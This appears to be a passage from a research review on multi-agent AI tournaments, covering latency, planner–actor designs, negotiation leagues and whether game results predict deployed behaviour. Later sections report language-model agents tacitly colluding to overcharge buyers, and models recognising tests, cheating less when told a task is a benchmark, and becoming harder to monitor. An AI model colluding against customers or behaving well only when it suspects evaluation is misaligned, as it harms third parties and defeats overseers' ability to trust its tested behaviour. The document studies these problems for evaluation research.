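Letting one model control all four players improved coordination when the game waited for the model to respond. But Gemini had to read four sets of observations and write four sets of actions, which raised its response time from 3.2 to 4.9 seconds. The benefit shrank at 250 milliseconds and mostly vanished at 40. A scaffold with memory and step-by-step reasoning had a similar effect on Gemini, and at 40 milliseconds it did worse than the bare model.

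Central control can also leave players idle. In *Multi-agent Framework for Time-Sensitive Complementary Collaboration in Minecraft* (2026), each call to a language model took about 20 seconds. Agents under a central planner had to wait for the planner, and then for the teammate with the longest job. Agents that planned for themselves avoided this wait but spent more time negotiating. Both kinds of team generally succeeded less often when the game ran in real time.

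Speed isn't the only obstacle to live teamwork. *GPTNT* (Parekh, McCallum and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of models in *Keep Talking and Nobody Explodes*, where one player sees a bomb and the other has the manual for defusing it. Nine of ten human pairs defused an entry-level bomb in real time, but no pair of models did. The models still struggled when the bomb had a single puzzle and the clock stopped while they thought. They hallucinated details, lost track of the bomb's state and rarely recovered from mistakes.

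### Delay and retaliation

Delay also weakens the threat of retaliation that sustains cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata, 2026), pairs of language-model agents played a continuous version of the game for 60 seconds. Each agent could change its choice every second, but the change took effect and became visible to the opponent only after a fixed delay.

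With the usual payoffs, defecting against a cooperator gains 2 points a second. If the delay is 5 seconds, the defector gains 10 points before the opponent's retaliation takes effect. An opponent that plays strict Tit for Tat then defects for just as long, and the defector loses 3 points a second, or 15 in total, for a net loss of 5. The defector comes out ahead if the opponent forgives early or the match ends first.

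The researchers tested delays from 0 to 20 seconds with GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. Mutual cooperation was most common with no delay, fell sharply at 5 and 10 seconds, and partly recovered at 15 and 20. They attribute the fall to the temptation to exploit slow retaliation, and the recovery to long delays interrupting the cycle in which players take turns punishing each other.

The fall in cooperation is easier to believe than the recovery. With a 20-second delay, a choice made at the start takes effect at 20 seconds, the reply at 40 and the response to that reply at 60, when the match ends. The researchers measured cooperation only in the last 20 seconds, so a cycle of retaliation hardly had time to begin. Longer matches would show whether cooperation recovers.

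It is also unclear how deliberate the exploitation was. One agent noticed that its opponent hadn't retaliated, took this as a sign of patience and defected again. The prompt had described the delay, so the agent may have misread the situation rather than planned to exploit it. The agents were also assigned a highly agreeable personality, which made them return quickly to cooperation and may have influenced the results.

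Both players always had the same delay, so the study doesn't show what happens when a fast agent plays with a slow one. The same reasoning suggests that the slow agent would be at a disadvantage. If only one player has a 10-second delay, its partner can defect for 10 seconds before being punished, but can respond almost immediately when the slow player defects.

### Four ways to divide the work

**A slow planner writes instructions for a fast actor.** *JEV-Star* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used this arrangement in StarCraft II. Jev chose the actions, with a median response time of 0.42 seconds, and GPT-6 Astra revised the plan about once a minute. The plan covers decisions such as how many workers to train, what to save for and when to attack.

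Jev alone failed to beat a weak built-in opponent (level 2) within 20 minutes and never built a second base. The software offered it only what it could afford at that moment, so it kept buying cheaper things and never saved enough for the base. With GPT-6's plans, it won all four games against levels 5 to 7. Level 7 is the strongest built-in opponent that doesn't cheat. The pair lost to level 8, which has a vision advantage.

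Ordinary code carried out part of the plan. When the plan called for saving, the software could remove cheaper purchases from Jev's list. The plan's own contribution is unknown because Ma and colleagues played only one full game with Jev alone, and between the two versions they also improved the lists and the code that carries out orders.

The combined system was much less successful in small battles, which depend on controlling each unit well. It won only 7 of 105 battles and destroyed 38% of enemy units, while Jev alone won 3 and destroyed 17%. GPT-6 wrote one plan per map and Jev chose separately for each unit, and nothing stopped several units from wasting shots on the same target.

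Li and Shi compared written advice with a direct channel between the two models, which they call a Latent Bridge. A language model represents what it has read and concluded as long lists of numbers. The bridge takes some of these lists from the slow model, converts them with a small network, and adds the results to the fast model's input as if they were eight extra pieces of text. Training changes only this small network and leaves the two large models as they were.

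| Game | Fast model alone | With text | With the direct channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 273 | 401 | 628 |
| RoadRunner | 0 | 475 | 608 |
| Seaquest | 57 | 143 | 125 |
| Q*bert | 65 | 185 | 146 |
| Space Invaders | 135 | 162 | 142 |
| Enduro | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| River Raid | 994 | 639 | 566 |

The direct channel was significantly better than text in Ms. Pac-Man and RoadRunner, but the differences in the other five games could be due to chance. Whether slow reasoning suits the game at all may matter more than how the advice is sent. The direct channel generally helped in the games where text also helped, and in River Raid, a game of steering and shooting, both kinds of advice lowered the score by more than a third compared with the fast model alone.

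Using text and the direct channel together never beat the better of the two alone, and it cut the RoadRunner score by 96%. The fast model's score of zero in that game is also misleading. When Li and Shi retrained the model's action-choosing part to tolerate extra input, the model scored well without advice, and all three arrangements tied.

**A slow teacher works between attempts.** Pan and colleagues removed the slow model from the game entirely. Their method, TORSI, repeats these steps:

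1. Jev plays practice tasks live, and the system records its failures.
2. GPT-6.1-sol studies the failures and tries out corrections in paused or slowed copies of the game.
3. It drafts written instructions, such as releasing the jump button before jumping again.
4. Jev tries the draft at full speed, and the teacher revises it.
5. Jev adopts the new instructions only if they raise its score on a separate set of tasks.

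Two rounds raised Jev's average on new test tasks from 13.5 to 24.2, with gains in all six types of game. Practice was essential to these gains. After one round, the full method reached 19.4, while instructions based only on records of Jev's failures, without practice, left the average at 13.1. Practice by the teacher alone or by Jev alone brought little or no benefit. This arrangement adds no waiting during play, but the teacher can't help when something new happens mid-game.

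**Slow models give orders and fixed code carries them out.** In Softmax's *Raid*, five players fight a boss that follows a published script. Every five seconds, each player gives one order that sets an aim, a target, a position and how to react to the boss's next warning. Ordinary code acts on it 24 times a second, so each order covers 120 steps.

The players have to choose their reactions in advance. One of the boss's moves takes four seconds and restores 400 points of its health unless someone interrupts it. A model that waited to see the move before ordering an interruption could easily be too late. Communication is also slow, because players can send each other only 32 characters at a time and each message arrives one turn late. A question and its answer take about ten seconds, and the fight becomes far harder after 240 seconds.

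### Parts of one agent, or separate players?

A planner and an actor from the same builder can rely on each other in ways that agents from different builders can't. The builder chooses the plan's format, tests it and can make the software enforce it. The direct channel depends even more on a shared builder, because it needs access to the slow model's internals and a small network trained for that particular pair. Entrants from different builders could only exchange messages or watch each other's actions.

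MOSAIC, a software platform, can put a trained policy and a language model on one team although they have never trained together. The policy is a small neural network that chooses actions directly, which makes it very fast. MOSAIC's documentation page *Heterogeneous Decision-Maker* proposes two-a-side soccer with a policy that has only played one against one. Such a policy should have no habits that depend on a particular partner, but it has also never needed to pass the ball, so it may be as poor a teammate as one with the wrong habits.

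Neither that page nor *MOSAIC* (Mousa, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports any results from mixed teams. The platform can also advance all players in lock-step. This allows a fair comparison of their decisions, but it removes the effect of speed, because the fast policy waits for the language model at every step.

| Study | Who works together | Different speeds during play? |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Planner and actor in one agent | Yes |
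| Li and Shi | Planner and actor in one agent | Yes |
| Pan and colleagues | Teacher and student in one system | No, the teacher is absent |
| Softmax | Players with separately written prompts | No, Claude runs them all on the same clock |
| Wang and colleagues | Separate copies of one model | No |
| Parekh and colleagues | Separate players, sometimes from different models | Possibly, but not as a controlled variable |
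| Mousa and colleagues | Trained policy and language model | No results |

The clear evidence that a slow model can help a fast one during play therefore comes from cases where both are parts of one agent. TORSI hints that help can also extend to models it wasn't designed for, because the instructions written for Jev, left unchanged, raised the average scores of three other models. But some of those models did worse in particular games, and they received finished instructions rather than a live teammate.

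Different models play one another at their natural speeds in *Four Bridges* (2026), a test of deception in which one player has information that the others lack. GPT-5.6 Terra typically took 2.4 seconds per turn and used 13 turns in a game, while Grok 4.6 took 8.7 seconds and used 4, so a slow model's proposals arrived after everyone else's. But speed was only weakly linked to the results. Slower models died somewhat more often when they lacked the information, and speed made no clear difference when they had it. The models also differed in skill, so the link may not be due to speed.

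### A partner with less skill

Chess research offers a way to study mismatched partners, although the partners differ in skill, not speed. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) used versions of chess in which a strong engine shares its side's moves with a weaker one. It reports that ordinary top engines were poor partners because they choose moves without considering who will play the next one. Engines built to play with weaker partners did better in these games than a leading engine based on DeepMind's AlphaZero, even though they were weaker at normal chess.

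An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a sacrifice wins 90% of games if the team's next move is right and loses otherwise, while a quiet move wins 60% whatever follows. A strong engine playing alone should sacrifice. If its partner plays next and finds the right move only 40% of the time, the sacrifice wins 36% of games and the quiet move is better.

The same logic probably applies to speed. A fast player with a slow teammate should avoid plans that need the teammate to respond within half a second, even if those plans would be best for two fast players. Nobody has yet shown that agents make this adjustment with a teammate they have never met.

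### What a direct test would vary

A tournament could test this by running each entrant in two versions, one at normal speed and one with an added delay. The program would be identical in both, so skill couldn't explain a difference in results. Organisers would then pair entrants from different builders in every combination of fast and slow.

Suppose pairs of fast players average 10 points and pairs of slow players average 4. If each player's speed adds to the team's score independently of its partner's, mixed pairs should average 7. An average of 5 would mean that the mismatch itself lowers the score, while 9 would mean that one fast player can make up for most of its partner's slowness. Where roles differ, each entrant should play both, because delay may matter much less to a player who plans than to one who has to react.

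Several other conditions would be worth changing one at a time:

- *The size of the delay.* The commenter on *AI Alignment via Slow Substrates* suggested measuring this as a ratio between the players' numbers of actions, since a second means something different in each game.
- *Practice.* Builders should be able to train or test their players at the delayed speed in some rounds, to see how much of the loss comes from unfamiliarity.
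- *Messages.* Comparing teams with and without a text channel would show whether a slow player is more useful as an adviser than as another pair of hands.
- *The clock.* Models that are naturally fast or slow also differ in skill, and a paused version of the game would measure that difference separately.
- *Knowledge of the partner.* Some players would learn their teammate's delay before the game, and others would have to discover it during play.

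## How far do tournament findings apply to deployed agents?

A deployed agent works for someone outside the laboratory, for example by ordering a company's supplies or booking a customer's trip. It has a lot in common with a tournament player. Its builder doesn't know who wrote the agents it will meet and can't agree on a plan with them beforehand. It may deal with the same agents many times, so how it treats one today can affect the offers it gets later. The other agents also change as their builders update them.

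The differences are large too:

| | In a tournament | In real use |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Fixed, public and applied by software | Partly unwritten and open to dispute |
| Aim | One known score | Several aims, some of which the owner never stated |
| Stakes | A ranking or a prize | Money, reputation and legal liability |
| Partners | The organisers assign them | Agents can often search, refuse and leave |
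| Builder's goal | To win this event | To serve many customers in many situations |

Letting players choose their partners can change which behaviour scores best. In the usual Prisoner's Dilemma, a player that always defects against Tit for Tat gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round. If it could leave after every round and find a new cooperative stranger, it would get 5 every time. If other players could see its record, cooperative ones would refuse to play with it. Partner choice can therefore help or hurt a defector, depending on what others can learn about its past. A round robin can't show which will happen, because every pair has to play.

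### A supply chain of negotiating programs

The Supply Chain Management League, part of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), is closer to business than most games. Each entrant runs factories in a simulated supply chain. A factory buys from factories one step earlier in the chain, makes a product and sells it to factories one step later. The agents negotiate quantities and prices by exchanging offers.

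The main difficulty for an agent is negotiating with several partners at once. Suppose a factory has 10 units to sell and four possible buyers. If it offers all 10 to each buyer and two accept, it has promised 20. If it offers two or three to each and two refuse, it is left with about half its goods. In the league's OneShot track, goods can't be carried over to the next day, so mistakes reduce a factory's profit immediately. In the Standard track, factories can store goods and arrange later deliveries, so they also have to plan ahead.

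ANAC (2025) lists the previous year's winners alongside the new entrants:

| Track | 2024 winner | Best new entrant in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OneShot | CautiousOneShotAgent, 1.0915 | CostAverseAgent, 1.0896 |
| Standard | PenguinAgent, 0.9922 | AS0, 1.0088 |

The 2024 OneShot winner outscored every new entrant, though only by 0.2%, and the organisers gave three newcomers a joint first prize. In the Standard track, the 2024 winner lost to AS0 by 1.7% but finished above the other two prizewinners. The league publishes its agents' code, so builders had more than a year to study the 2024 winners for weaknesses, but only AS0 clearly outscored one of them.

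Later results also suggest that good agents keep doing well. ANAC's *Tournament 19203 Results* gives scores from a series of OneShot runs on the league's server. The runs are undated and not labelled as an official final, but they probably belong to the 2026 season, because most of the agents weren't in the 2025 contest. In eight runs with 20 or 21 agents each, Rchan, one of the joint winners from 2025, always finished in the top four. AlmostEqualAgent, another joint winner, finished between fifth and ninth. A newcomer, LatticeOneshotAgent, came first in seven of the eight.

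AlmostEqualAgent scored only 1.1% to 2.6% less than the leader, so its fall was less serious than it looks. In the run with 21 agents, the top 12 were within 2.3% of one another, while the last-placed agent earned 56% as much as the first. Many builders had apparently found a competent way to run a factory and had little to gain by refining it.

These scores show that particular programs last, but not which parts of their strategies are responsible. Success may depend mostly on balancing purchases against sales, which an agent needs to do whoever its partners are. That skill would last longer than a trick that works against one opponent, like the openings that StarCraft bots learned and then had to abandon.

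Alternatively, the field may have changed less than the new names suggest. All eight agents in the 2025 final results came from two Japanese universities, and every builder could read the same published code. An agent that does well in this group might do worse among agents from unconnected builders. The basic task also stayed the same, so the results are little evidence of how these agents would handle new kinds of contract or new regulations.

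### Language models as competing firms

The supply-chain agents earn more by making better deals. Firms can also earn more by competing less, and language models can learn or be told to do this. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) tested agents running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in two games from economics. Each agent ran in a separate session and couldn't message the others.

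The first game divides a network's capacity among bidders in proportion to their bids, and everyone pays what they bid. Suppose two agents each value the whole capacity at 2. At the equilibrium, both bid 0.5, so each gets half the capacity (worth 1) and keeps 0.5 after paying. If both bid 0.1 instead, they still get half each and keep 0.9.

The second is the *Cournot game*, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as their total output rises. Each firm would like the others to produce less so that it can sell more at a high price.

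The agents' behaviour depended on the prompt. They settled at the equilibrium when instructed to maximize their profit in the current round only, but often cooperated when the prompt described several rounds and made clear that everyone could gain.

In the bidding game, though, much of the collusive strategy came from the prompt, which explained that lower bids would benefit everyone, suggested a low bid as a signal, and advised punishing an opponent that took advantage. An agent that follows this advice hasn't discovered collusion by itself. When simply told to maximize profit over several rounds, agents in both games changed their choices only slowly. Yao and colleagues don't report a comparison that separates the effect of the hints from that of a longer game.

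Their two-firm Cournot example shows how cooperation developed:

1. Both firms began at the equilibrium output of 5 units.
2. In round 2, one firm cut its output to 4. The other stayed at 5.
3. The first firm then went down to 3.75, and the second followed to 4.
4. By round 5, both were producing 3.75, which gives them the highest possible joint profit.

The researchers then made one firm raise its output to 5.625. The other retaliated by producing 5, and returned to 3.75 after the first firm cut its output below the cooperative level. Cooperation broke down near the end of the ten rounds. One firm raised its output to 4.5 in round 9, and the last round included a purely selfish best response. Even so, these agents cooperated for longer than theory predicts for selfish players who know which round is last.

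### Who pays for the cooperation?

In this example, the price is 15 minus the total number of units the firms make, and production costs nothing. At the equilibrium they make 10 units and the price is 5. When they cooperate, they make 7.5 units and the price is 7.5.

Buyers gain the difference between what a unit is worth to them and what they pay. That difference shrinks steadily from 15 minus the price for the keenest buyer to zero for the last one, so the total is half of (15 − price) × quantity:

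| | Output of each firm | Price | Profit of both firms | Gain to buyers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing | 5 | 5 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Cooperating | 3.75 | 7.5 | 56.25 | 28.13 | 84.38 |

When the firms cooperate, they gain 6.25 and the buyers lose 21.88. Most of the buyers' loss goes to no one, because people who would have paid 5 or 6 for a unit no longer buy one.

The firms face a Prisoner's Dilemma with each other. Each earns 28.1 when both cooperate by producing 3.75, and 25 when both compete. If one cheats by producing 5.625 while the other still produces 3.75, the cheat earns 31.6 and the cooperator 21.1. If each firm would respond to cheating by competing forever, a cheat gains 3.5 once and loses 3.1 in every later round, so cooperation can last when the chance of another round is at least 53%. Two firms that cooperated to overcharge their customers would receive the highest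 score on *CoopEval*'s scale from 0 to 1.

Yao and colleagues say the cooperative result maximizes "social welfare", but their measure counts only the players' payoffs. In the bidding game it leaves out the network's operator, whose income falls from 1 to 0.2 in the example above. Economists would call both cases collusion. Such collusion would be hard to police because competition law mostly targets agreements between firms, and these agents never exchanged a message.

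A high cooperation score is desirable only if the cooperation doesn't harm anyone outside the game. The standard Prisoner's Dilemma tournament has no outsiders, so it can't distinguish an agent that would be a helpful colleague from one that would join a price-fixing ring. Adding a customer whose losses count toward the agents' scores would show the difference.

Cooperation failed among more than two firms when the agents could see only total output, even though that total and a firm's own output determine its profit. It also stopped abruptly when one firm valued its output much more highly than the other. Real firms are usually unequal, so collusion may be harder to sustain in practice than between two identical agents. A marketplace might also discourage collusion by publishing only total output. But the study presents individual runs, mostly without success rates, so we can't tell from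 it how often agents would collude. Yao and colleagues also mention earlier experiments in which some agents raised prices above the competitive level and others behaved almost at random.

### A market where agents choose their partners

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulation that Microsoft researchers built to study what happens when agents can choose whom to deal with. Assistant agents represent customers, and service agents represent businesses. An assistant can search for businesses, exchange messages with them, receive proposals and pay, according to InfoQ (2025). All the customers and businesses are invented so that the researchers can repeat each experiment exactly.

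The leading models came close to the best possible combined result for customers and businesses, but only when the search was ideal. Results got much worse as the market grew. Assistants given more options didn't compare more of them. The researchers suggest this may be due to difficulty with long inputs. DIGIT quotes their finding that models also differed in how easily others could manipulate them, and that gaps in performance widened as markets became more complex.

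Every model tested strongly favoured the first proposal it received, which gave a fast response 10 to 30 times as much advantage as better quality. Suppose one restaurant's agent offers a meal for $20 and another offers the same meal for $15 a second later. If the customer's agent usually accepts the first reasonable offer, the cheaper restaurant gains little from its lower price and would benefit more from faster software.

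Tournaments have found a related weakness. In *Cooperate to Compete*, AI players agreed to almost every deal, mostly without making a counteroffer. In both settings, the models seem too willing to accept the offer they have. But a player that accepts a poor deal in the board game mainly harms itself, whereas customers' agents that do so in a market change what businesses compete on. A contest that assigns partners one at a time would miss this, because players never have two offers to choose between.

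Speed matters here for a different reason than in real-time games. A slow Pac-Man player loses because the ghosts have moved by the time it acts, whereas the slow restaurant's offer is still good when it arrives.

A contest between independently built agents that can choose their trading partners would resemble an open market more closely than either the supply-chain league or the marketplace does. The league's agents are written independently, but the simulation decides who can trade with whom, whereas the marketplace lets agents choose their partners but uses only agents designed by Microsoft's researchers.

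However, open markets may not become common. Microsoft's introduction to its Magentic Marketplace project describes two alternatives: only one side of a market might use agents, or companies might run closed platforms and tightly control how agents interact. The owner of a closed platform could supply every agent, and findings about independently built agents would then matter much less.

### Do models behave differently when they recognise a test?

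A bot like Tit for Tat plays the same way whether or not anything depends on the result, but a language model may not. If it behaves well only because the situation looks like a test, its behaviour in a tournament is a poor guide to how it will behave once deployed.

Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American models within a few months. A model may write down its suspicion while it reasons, but researchers can't rely on seeing it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports signs from pre-release testing that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

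A model that often suspects it is being tested can't necessarily tell tests from real use, because it might suspect a test everywhere. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines both a model's tendency to distinguish the two and its ability to do so. Models can also make the dangerous mistake of treating a real situation as a test. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases where Claude models were told in the test instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty setup had connected them to real systems.

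Evidence is mixed on whether agents behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use at OpenAI. In these situations, an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task and has to decide what to do. All six models did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if suspecting a test made them behave better.

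Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was measuring had a large effect. Correct and false descriptions of the purpose shifted its success rate in opposite directions. Models that most often stated a wrong purpose also had the largest gaps between tests and real use, possibly because they were trying to do well on something the test didn't measure.

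*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports preliminary experiments that found a stronger effect in a newer model, Anthropic's Fable 5.2. In a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, the model cheated in 34% of attempts. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a sentence describing the task as part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. This fits Hsu and Arnesen's result better than it first seems, because the sentence reveals the purpose of the test as well as its existence. But the finding comes from one task and one added sentence, which peralice picked as the most "telling" change from an earlier post.

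Developers' own reports don't settle the question. Anthropic's audit of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of being tested to a specific choice in 43% of transcripts (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). The published results don't show whether that awareness made the choices better or worse.

Most tournament prompts openly describe a game with rules and points, so a model doesn't have to detect that it is being tested. It still has to infer what the organisers want to see. It may cooperate if it treats the Prisoner's Dilemma as a test of decency, or compete if it treats the game as a test of strategic skill. This could partly explain why models wrote less cooperative strategies when Zúñiga Bolívar disguised the game as a trade negotiation or another real-world situation. Organisers could check by running the same matches with different stated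 purposes. If cooperation changed a lot, the results would reflect what the models inferred about the tournament's purpose as well as their strategies.

### The case for tournaments as an early warning

A failure in a simple game matters because real use rarely makes the task easier. There is no obvious reason to expect an agent that accepts almost every offer from an AI opponent to bargain harder with a supplier's agent. Programs written by the best language models failed to settle on whether a light meant "cat" or "dog", and separately built agents at two companies could just as easily assign different meanings to the same status code. This can happen even when the models are neither hostile nor badly designed.

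Tournaments also test an agent against agents built by other people, which a company's own tests usually don't. A builder who tests an agent only against in-house partners may never discover that it relies on conventions only those partners share, or that it plays badly against an unusual opponent. Finding these problems in a game costs little, and nobody loses money when the agent fails. Researchers can also save a position, change one condition and play it again, as they did in Diplomacy, whereas a company can't repeat a negotiation with a real customer.

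Tournament results can overstate or understate the risk from deployed agents. Battlecode's rules made betrayal the sensible choice, so frequent betrayal there doesn't suggest that the same builders would write treacherous business software. Good behavior in a tournament is also only weak evidence that an agent will behave well once deployed, because a game can expose only the failures that its rules allow. An ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma tournament, for example, gives entrants no way to overcharge a customer.

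### The case against using games as forecasts

Tournament results can serve as early warnings that a failure is possible, but they can't forecast how often it will happen, because its frequency in games changes too easily. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from cooperating in most moves to cooperating in almost none when matches became shorter. Gemini 3.1 Pro competed or colluded depending on its instructions. Deployed agents will get their instructions from thousands of owners who want different things, and no tournament has sampled those instructions.

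New versions also replace old ones quickly. If one sentence changes Fable 5.2's behaviour but hardly affects Fable 5.1's, a careful study of the older model can be out of date by the time anyone acts on it. The mix of agents will change too, because owners will drop agents that lose money and copy those that make it. Under some rules in *CoopEval*, this kind of selection raised scores almost to the maximum, so even an accurate measurement of today's agents could be a poor estimate of next year's.

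Findings that come with an explanation should apply to deployed agents more reliably than percentages do. A figure such as "agents keep 70% of their agreements" depends on the models, the prompts and the game. But the payoffs explain why cooperation is harder to sustain when retaliation is slow, so that finding should apply to any agent that pursues its own gain and can exploit the delay. Someone still has to check that deployed agents are in that situation. For example, retaliation hardly matters if a supplier's agent has a contract that a court will enforce.

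Researchers could measure the gap between tournament and deployed behavior directly by comparing matched decisions, as Hsu and Arnesen did. A company could enter its purchasing agent in a negotiation tournament and record how often it accepts the first offer, then measure the same thing in its real purchases. If enough companies did this, researchers could see whether the agents that bargain hardest in the tournament also bargain hardest in real purchases, even if acceptance rates differ between the two settings.
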